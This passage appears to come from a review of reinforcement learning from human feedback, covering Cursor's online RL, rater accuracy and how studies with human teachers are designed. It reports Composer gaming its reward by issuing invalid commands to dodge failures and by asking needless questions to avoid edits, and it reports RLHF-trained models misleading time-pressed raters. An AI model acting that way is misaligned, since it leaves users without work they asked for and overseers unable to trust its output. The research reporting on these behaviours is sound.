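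Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that earlier work underestimated the benefit of feedback because it used language models as judges. They took cases with planted errors where only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem. A strong model preferred that reply 81 per cent of the time when the smaller model had written both versions, but only 55 per cent of the time when the larger one had. Such misjudgements could have hidden some of the benefit in Liu and colleagues' tests, which also used a language model as the judge. They don't explain why results from the same judge improved on one set of questions and declined on the other. Because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual replies, their results don't show that training on feedback makes a model better with new users.

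### Reinforcement learning from conversations

Jin and colleagues did train a model on user feedback, and they kept each user's tastes separate. They had a language model summarise a person's past conversations into a short description, or persona. When the person criticised a reply, the model rewrote it to take account of the criticism, which produced a comparison between the new reply y⁺ and the old one y⁻. Training then maximised the average of

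ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply after reading the conversation and the persona, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly each comparison counts. If training doubles the probability of the new reply and halves that of the old one, the expression in square brackets rises from 0 to ln 4, about 1.39. The user never has to compare two replies, because the complaint implies which is better.

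A second method handles requests that drew no response. The model writes 64 replies, and a reward model picks the best and worst for someone with that persona. This avoids having to interpret the person's silence.

Jin and colleagues tested the models on later conversations from 100 users. A language model compared the new replies with ChatGPT's original ones, and each model could see the user's persona. The starting model won 31.3 per cent of the comparisons. Training on rewrites that ignored the feedback raised this to 47.3 per cent, and training on rewrites that used it raised it to 54.9 per cent. About a third of the gain therefore came from the users' feedback. In a separate check, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 72.6 per cent of the time.

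The method depends heavily on discarding bad feedback. Without a filter to remove poor rewrites and low-quality examples, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The experiment itself may have created some of the bad feedback. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with another model's, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. A user's complaint that ChatGPT had left out the statistics could therefore follow a reply that included them.

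Training on 1,268 people who each contributed a few conversations worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten people. A model that has to serve new users may therefore learn better from many people with little patience than from a few who are willing to contribute a lot.

Jin and colleagues also tried feedback that only pointed out where a mistake was. After training on 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, a model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. But a program simulated the users and took the location of each mistake from existing human labels. Real users would have to locate the mistake themselves, and Koppol and colleagues' participants found picking out part of a clip more demanding than any other kind of feedback.

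### Putting a price on attention

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. Programmers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. They give feedback simply by working, but every bad suggestion distracts them.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described in 2025 how the company trains the model on these decisions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

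0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25, so the model should otherwise stay silent. Every suggestion carries a penalty of 0.25 for taking the programmer's attention, whether or not it is useful, and acceptance adds 1. Krueger and colleagues penalise each question in the same way.

More generally, if acceptance earns a and rejection loses c, the model should show a suggestion when ap is greater than c(1 − p), or

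p > c / (a + c).

| Price of attention | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Show a suggestion when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 75% |

Without a penalty for interrupting, the model would interrupt at every opportunity. The designer still has to choose the penalty, and the right one presumably varies between programmers and over the day. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

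The model learns by a policy gradient method, which, like COACH's update, makes a suggestion more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. The calculation is correct only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect users' reactions before it can take the next step. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and with over 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time. The editor records which suggestion was on the screen, so the programmer's reaction time no longer matters, and the remaining delay comes from the company's own system.

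The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79, and reject 49 instead of 70. The new model therefore interrupted programmers less, while the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. The company reports only these two ratios, and acceptance doesn't show whether the code was good.

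### When the agent works for longer

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours. The gains were small, but they came from people's real work. In a comparison between groups of users, 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied messages.

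Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. The company fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad examples.

In the other case, Composer started using up the user's attention with clarifying questions. It asked them to put off risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Without intervention, it would have made far fewer edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues changed the reward to prevent this but do not say exactly how. One possible remedy is to penalize needless questions, just as Tab's reward penalizes unwanted suggestions.

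Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect this delay to grow to several hours or more as the model takes on longer tasks in the background. They think the feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. That would save users effort but bring back the credit assignment problem. If a programmer rejects a result that took 50 edits, the rejection doesn't show which edits were wrong.

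### What can a rater check in three minutes?

Companies can pay people to judge replies, but paid raters also have limited time. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers and ten programming students to check a model's work. The readers saw the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

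Each rater judged output from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. The reward used in training was meant to imitate human approval. The readers' task appears twice because the researchers tried two reward models, one specific to the task and one general.

| Task | Rater errors, before | Rater errors, after | Wrong output approved, before | Wrong output approved, after |
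|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. Readers used all three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. To finish one in three minutes, a rater would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute, several times faster than most people can. The raters therefore had to rely on the model's argument, which the training had made more convincing.

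A later check casts doubt on how often ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the model had seen only the start of each passage during training, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model had not seen the passage at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When the researchers supplied the full text and used a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or retrain the programming model.

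This weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people. There is still evidence that hurried raters are inaccurate, because the readers were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time even before the models had this training, and guessing would have made them wrong about 50 per cent of the time. But Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit for each task, so we can't tell from the study how much an extra minute would have helped.

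Evidence from raters who set their own pace is mixed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggestions from an AI system. Time and accuracy were uncorrelated in a simple comparison, but in another analysis, people who spent longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors. Neither result isolates the effect of time, because people slow down both when they are careful and when an item is hard.

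Judging long texts carefully takes far more time than comparing two clips of a robot, which took White and colleagues' participants seven seconds or so. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities, taking a median of 5.2 minutes a pair. At that pace, PEBBLE's 1,400 comparisons would take about 120 hours instead of under three. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers and other annotators spent about 242 hours on some 3,000 judgements of a model's work. Their time was worth an estimated $48,500, or about $16 a judgement.

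## How should studies with real teachers be designed?

Human judgement is slow and can be expensive, so researchers often test their methods with a simulated teacher instead. A fair comparison needs many runs, because two runs of the same method can differ by chance. *CueLearner* (2025) presents a method meant for human feedback, but its developers considered real annotators impractical for so many runs, so they used them only in a final test with a real robot. A literature review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that researchers tested fewer than half of the new preference-learning algorithms from 2012 to 2024 with people other than themselves.

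Comparing methods with the same human teachers is also difficult. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, point out that participants learn the task, get tired and lose interest, so a person's teaching changes between the first method and the second. A simulated teacher can start afresh each time. Their experiment trained 100 agents with each of 36 simulated teachers. At ten minutes per agent, people would have needed 600 hours to teach all 3,600.

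### Simulated teachers with deliberate flaws

The simplest simulated teacher always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered this unrealistic and built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with five teachers, each with one flaw.

| Flaw | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Usually prefers the better clip, but less reliably when the two are close |
| Mistakes | Reverses 10 per cent of its answers |
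| Short memory | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Ties | Calls the clips equal when their rewards are similar |

The first and third flaws come from one formula. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

e^(βR₁) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂)), where R = Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ.

Here rₜ is the reward at step t of a clip with H steps, β sets how consistent the teacher is, and γ sets how fast the teacher forgets earlier steps. With β = 1 and no forgetting (γ = 1), the teacher picks the better clip 73 per cent of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by 1, and 95 per cent when they differ by 3. The forgetful teacher has γ = 0.9, so a reward 20 steps before the end counts for 12 per cent of its value.

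Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an older method. Both performed fairly well with skipped questions and ties but often badly with wrong answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same five flaws to a teacher who labels single clips.

None of these programs responds late, tires or leaves, and their flaws stay the same throughout. Suppose the share of answers that a real teacher mistakenly reverses rises steadily from zero to 20 per cent. The average is the same 10 per cent as in the benchmark, but most of the mistakes come late, when the agent has improved and may need the teacher to make finer distinctions.

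Bignold and colleagues varied two other qualities in Mountain Car. Accuracy was the chance that a judgement was right, and availability was the share of steps on which the teacher could give one. Each ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in increments of 20. A small amount of mostly accurate feedback greatly sped up learning, and further feedback added less and less. Performance dropped most when accuracy fell to 40 per cent, meaning most judgements were wrong.

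A simulated teacher with 20 per cent availability judges a random fifth of the steps throughout training. A person who judges every step for the first two minutes of a ten-minute session and then leaves has the same availability, but the agent gets no feedback on anything it does later. Bignold and colleagues list delay among the human characteristics worth simulating and suggest doing so by holding back some signals at random, but they did not try it. The simulated teacher for DQN-TAMER was more realistic in both respects because it responded late and stopped at a set time.

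Researchers now also use language models to simulate the person. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate a user with a fixed list of preferences. One simulated user answered truthfully, and the other contradicted the list and kept changing its answers. Real teachers probably fall between the two.

The choice of language model used to simulate the user can change the result. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) kept the AI assistant the same in 90 simulated cooking episodes and changed only the model that played the user. The assistant succeeded within the time limit in 2.2 per cent of episodes with one weak model, and in 21.1 to 28.9 per cent with the other three. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) is more encouraging, since its simulated users produced pass rates close to those with real people. But only three people took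 part, and in both studies the user was working with an assistant, not teaching an agent.

### How far do people differ from an error-free teacher?

*Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (Tegen, Davidsson and Persson, 2023) compared human teachers with a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. Eighteen unpaid volunteers taught a program to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. They saw one, three, six or nine pictures at once and had four seconds to label each set. The simulated teacher then labelled the same pictures. The task was image classification, not reinforcement learning, but the volunteers were under the same kind of time pressure as someone teaching a fast agent.

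With one or three pictures at a time, people taught about as well as the simulated teacher. With six, their learners started worse but caught up towards the end of the 30 sets. With nine, a clear gap remained. Tegen and colleagues show the gap in graphs but give no figure for it, so the study is better evidence that the gap grows with workload than of its exact size.

The main cause was lack of time. Nine pictures in four seconds leave 0.44 seconds for each, which is less than the shortest mean response time in Hockley's search tasks, while three pictures leave 1.33 seconds for each.

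The design of the system probably made the errors worse. Once the learner had enough examples, it marked its own guess on each picture, and any guess the volunteer left unchanged counted as the volunteer's label. Suppose the guesses are right 70 per cent of the time and a hurried volunteer checks five pictures out of nine. The other four then contain 1.2 wrong labels on average, so 13 per cent of all the labels are wrong even if the volunteer corrected every wrong guess among the five.

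In a second version, the learner hid the pictures it was most sure about and showed the rest, an average of 62 per cent. This worked better when there were many pictures, because people could concentrate on the ones the learner more often got wrong. Its guesses were right for 85 per cent of the hidden pictures and 64 per cent of the visible ones.

People can differ from a simulated teacher without being mistaken, because the simulated teacher is error-free only by the standard of the programmed reward. In *Residual Reward Models*, most of the five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward in some comparisons, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy. The eight people in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards, yet their agents did nearly as well as those with simulated ratings. In *Video-Based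 Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, human labels led to slightly higher scores than a program's labels on two of seven datasets. A researcher who counts every disagreement with the programmed reward as a human error will underestimate the teachers.

### Practice, session length and breaks

Teachers get better with practice, so a study that gives them none partly measures how fast they learn the controls. Knox and Stone published the instructions for their TAMER experiments. Tetris teachers without a computer science background practised for about ten minutes. They first learned the keys, then heard two suggestions about strategy and practised again for as long as they liked. The real session took about 15 minutes. Mountain Car teachers first drove the car themselves until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like. Each then trained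 three agents, and they were told to expect to improve.

Practice also uses up patience. If a person practises for ten minutes before a 15-minute session, 40 per cent of their time has gone before the researcher records anything. Practice can also favour one condition over another. *TRAFA* (2026), a study of people who received feedback from a system while doing a task, gave no practice trials to avoid steering them towards one type of feedback.

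When a person and an agent work together, the person's improvement can be mistaken for the agent's. *i-Sim2Real* (2022) discusses this problem for a robot that plays table tennis with people. Rallies may get longer because the player has learned to send the ball where the robot can return it. The researchers therefore compared models at the end of training, when most of the human learning was probably over, and did not tell players which model they were facing. If the agent can perform the task alone, a simpler method is to stop its learning and test it without the teacher, as Knox and colleagues did with Tetris.

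A fair comparison of feedback tools also has to account for how long people spend using each one. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts used each of two tools for seven three-minute rounds. Fixing the number of answers instead would have given the slower tool more human time. At the pace of White and colleagues' participants, for example, 100 ratings take about 7 minutes and 100 comparisons about 11.5. Each visit in the 2025 study lasted around two hours, which may help explain why it had only ten participants, too few to claim statistical significance.

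Breaks reduce fatigue, but they can also make it harder to detect. Tegen and colleagues scheduled a break after each part, while Knox and Stone told Tetris teachers by email that they could stop the program whenever they needed to. Letting teachers choose when to rest is kinder to them, but if tired teachers rest and others don't, their feedback may look equally steady. A study of fatigue therefore has to record when each person paused and for how long.

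### The order of conditions

Tegen and colleagues gave everyone the conditions in the same order, from one picture up to nine, so the hardest came last, when people had the most practice but were also the most tired. At each level, the version that hid some pictures always came second, so practice may account for some of its advantage.

Random order spreads these effects across the conditions. The 20 participants in *TRAFA* tried seven conditions in random order and then did all seven again in a new order, with a fresh sequence of coloured targets for every trial. This does not remove lasting effects, since someone who has just taught an infuriating agent may be harsher or more generous with the next one. Giving each person only one condition avoids that problem but takes more participants, because people differ so much.

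### What the instructions change

Small changes in wording can alter how much feedback people give. In Knox and colleagues' first Tetris experiment, the instructions began "If it has made a good move, press", with "bad" replacing "good" for the other key. People responded so often that the researchers feared they would see little difference between conditions in the second experiment. They changed the wording to "If you feel it is necessary to reward it, press", with "punish" replacing "reward" for the other key, and feedback became less frequent. The two groups compared were nearly identical but came from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. The wording is still a plausible cause, because the first version makes feedback sound like a duty while the second leaves it to the teacher's judgement. Feedback rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare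 without the exact instructions.

Instructions can also affect delay. Knox and Stone told Mountain Car teachers to press the key very soon after the behaviour and never to reward an action they only expected. This was sensible for training TAMER, which cannot use feedback about the future. But people who follow these instructions will respond faster than they naturally would, and will suppress the habit of encouraging the next action, which Thomaz and colleagues saw with Sophie.

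The Tetris instructions, emailed to students and researchers in artificial intelligence, said that anyone who got bored because the agent was too good could speed it up and stop giving feedback. Most of the Tetris teachers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, and some may have done so because the instructions allowed it. By contrast, the Mountain Car instructions warned teachers not to settle for an agent that was merely "good enough".

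### Payment, dropouts and exclusions

Payment affects how long people stay. Tegen and colleagues did not pay their participants. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, paid online participants an average of £10.42 for a questionnaire that took about 57 minutes. Knox and Stone offered a choice of vodka or dinner to whoever trained the best Tetris agent on the first real attempt. A prize for the best agent gives people a reason to keep teaching, while a flat fee encourages them to finish quickly. Studies that use either one don't show how long someone would teach a household robot if the only reward were that the robot improved.

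Researchers also need to account for everyone who started. *InterPReT* (2026) recruited 39 people to teach an agent to drive around a track. Four did not finish for personal or technical reasons, and the researchers removed a fifth because that person's performance was more than three standard deviations from the mean. The remaining 34 had a mean of 49.3 and a standard deviation of 13.6, so the rule would exclude anyone below about 9 or above about 90. Such a rule can keep a faulty recording from distorting the average, but it can also remove a teacher for whom the method failed completely.

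A study of when people volunteer feedback should treat giving none as a result. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people for giving no feedback, but those people still belong in the count of how much feedback people gave, even if they can't contribute to an analysis of its content.

### The trap in studying only successful teachers

Exclusions do the most harm when the method under test affects who gets excluded. Suppose 20 people teach an ordinary agent and another 20 teach one that sometimes misbehaves. In each group, ten diligent people respond to 60 of every 100 moves, and ten casual people respond to 30. The misbehaviour does not change how often people respond, but it makes the agent harder to train.

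| | Ordinary agent | Misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent teachers who succeed | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Casual teachers who succeed | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Responses per 100 moves, all teachers | 45 | 45 |
| Responses per 100 moves, successful teachers only | 47 | 57 |

Misbehaviour has filtered out the casual teachers, so a researcher who looks only at the successful teachers will wrongly conclude that it increases feedback by more than a fifth.

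Knox and colleagues ran this risk when they analyzed only successful Tetris teachers, because they excluded far more people who taught reactive agents than people who taught ordinary ones. They warned that selecting people by performance biases the results on performance, but considered it justified for studying how often people gave feedback. As the example shows, such selection can also bias measures of feedback frequency.

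Their earlier exclusions were also uneven across groups. They removed people who barely responded or stopped early: two from the ordinary group, four from the reactive group, and nine from the group whose agents misbehaved on someone else's schedule. Some of those nine may have given up because their agents behaved badly for no visible reason.

The same thing happens when a study follows only the teachers who stay. Suppose six teachers rate their workload at 30 out of 100 and four rate it at 70, for an average of 46. If those four leave before the next session, the average falls to 30, and teaching seems to have become easier although nobody's rating has changed.

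The safest main analysis keeps all participants in the group they started in and treats leaving as an outcome. Researchers can publish their exclusion rules before collecting data, then report the results with and without the exclusions. They can also select people by something measured before the teaching starts. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared the 15 participants with the best test scores, which the agent could not have affected.

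### Many runs, few people

Researchers often train several agents from each person's feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, seven people rated clips of a simulated robot arm. The researchers trained five reward models from each person's ratings, so the 35 models represent only seven teachers.

If seven teachers each train an agent five times, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 between teachers and 5 between runs for the same teacher, the standard error of the average is √(10²/7 + 5²/35), or 3.9. Treating all 35 runs as independent gives √(125/35), or 1.9, which makes the result look about twice as precise as it is. More runs per teacher would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few teachers. Coroiu and colleagues avoided this error in their own experiment by analysing measurements of people separately from measurements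 of individual answers.

### What studies usually measure

Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and reviewed 20 robot studies, all with real participants. The table shows which human measures those studies used.

| Measure | Studies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Number of signals | 8 |
| Satisfaction | 5 |
| Cognitive load | 5 |
| User experience or learning effects | 4 |
| Correctness of feedback | 2 |
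| Timing of feedback | 1 |
| Trust | 1 |
| Perceived safety | 1 |

The number of signals is easy to record because the robot needs the signals anyway. Timing takes little more work, since the computer can store the time of every key press. Yet only one study in the review evaluated timing. Ten of the 20 studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Five were larger, but their participants did not represent the people who would use the robots. The review covers one database and one field, so it may have missed relevant work.

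The list also lacks a measure of how well teachers think the agent is learning, which could help explain why their feedback fades. Hilpert and colleagues tested whether people can judge an agent's progress by watching it. Their 34 online participants saw videos of a cleaning robot and of a robot arm pushing a box of medicine, at early, middle and late stages of training. After each video, they estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned. The average estimates rose over time and closely followed the robots' actual progress. Participants also noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the arm was ahead later.

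A teacher who stops when the agent seems good enough may therefore often be right. But individual estimates can be poor even when their average is accurate. The participants also only watched the robots, and the researchers had told them what earned the robots rewards. Earlier interviews with nine people revealed more fundamental misunderstandings. Some thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety.

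Researchers could ask teachers for the same estimate every few minutes. If a teacher gives less feedback while their estimate is high, they are probably satisfied. If the estimate is low, they are more likely to be discouraged. Each question interrupts the teaching, so researchers should ask only a few, at natural pauses.

### What to report

Six quantities would let readers judge how much a method asks of its teachers and compare it with others.

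| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| Signals given | The number of each kind per person and per minute, with the exact instructions |
| Human minutes | Time spent teaching, watching, waiting, practising and resting, each listed separately |
| Response delay | The median and the slowest tenth, at the start and end of the session |
| Workload | The same questionnaire for every condition, including answers from people who stopped early |
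| Dropout | How many people started, left or were excluded in each condition, with times and reasons |
| Results for each person | One result per teacher, including those whose agents failed |

Studies should report how many minutes teachers spend, because a count of signals or corrections leaves out the time spent watching the agent. They should also report more than the average response delay, since the slowest responses are most likely to fall outside the agent's window for assigning credit.

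Results for each teacher can reveal patterns that an average hides. Late in training, 23 of the 79 agents in Knox and colleagues' second experiment cleared at most one line of Tetris per game, and 47 cleared more than 100. Only two cleared between 5 and 20. The average describes almost none of these teachers' results. A method that raises it might help the struggling teachers or only the successful ones.

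Publishing individual results also helps later researchers. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* compares a new robot system with an earlier one, but its survey comparison covers only overall quality. The earlier study reported no other survey measure and did not publish individual responses, so the new study had no earlier fatigue scores to compare with its own.
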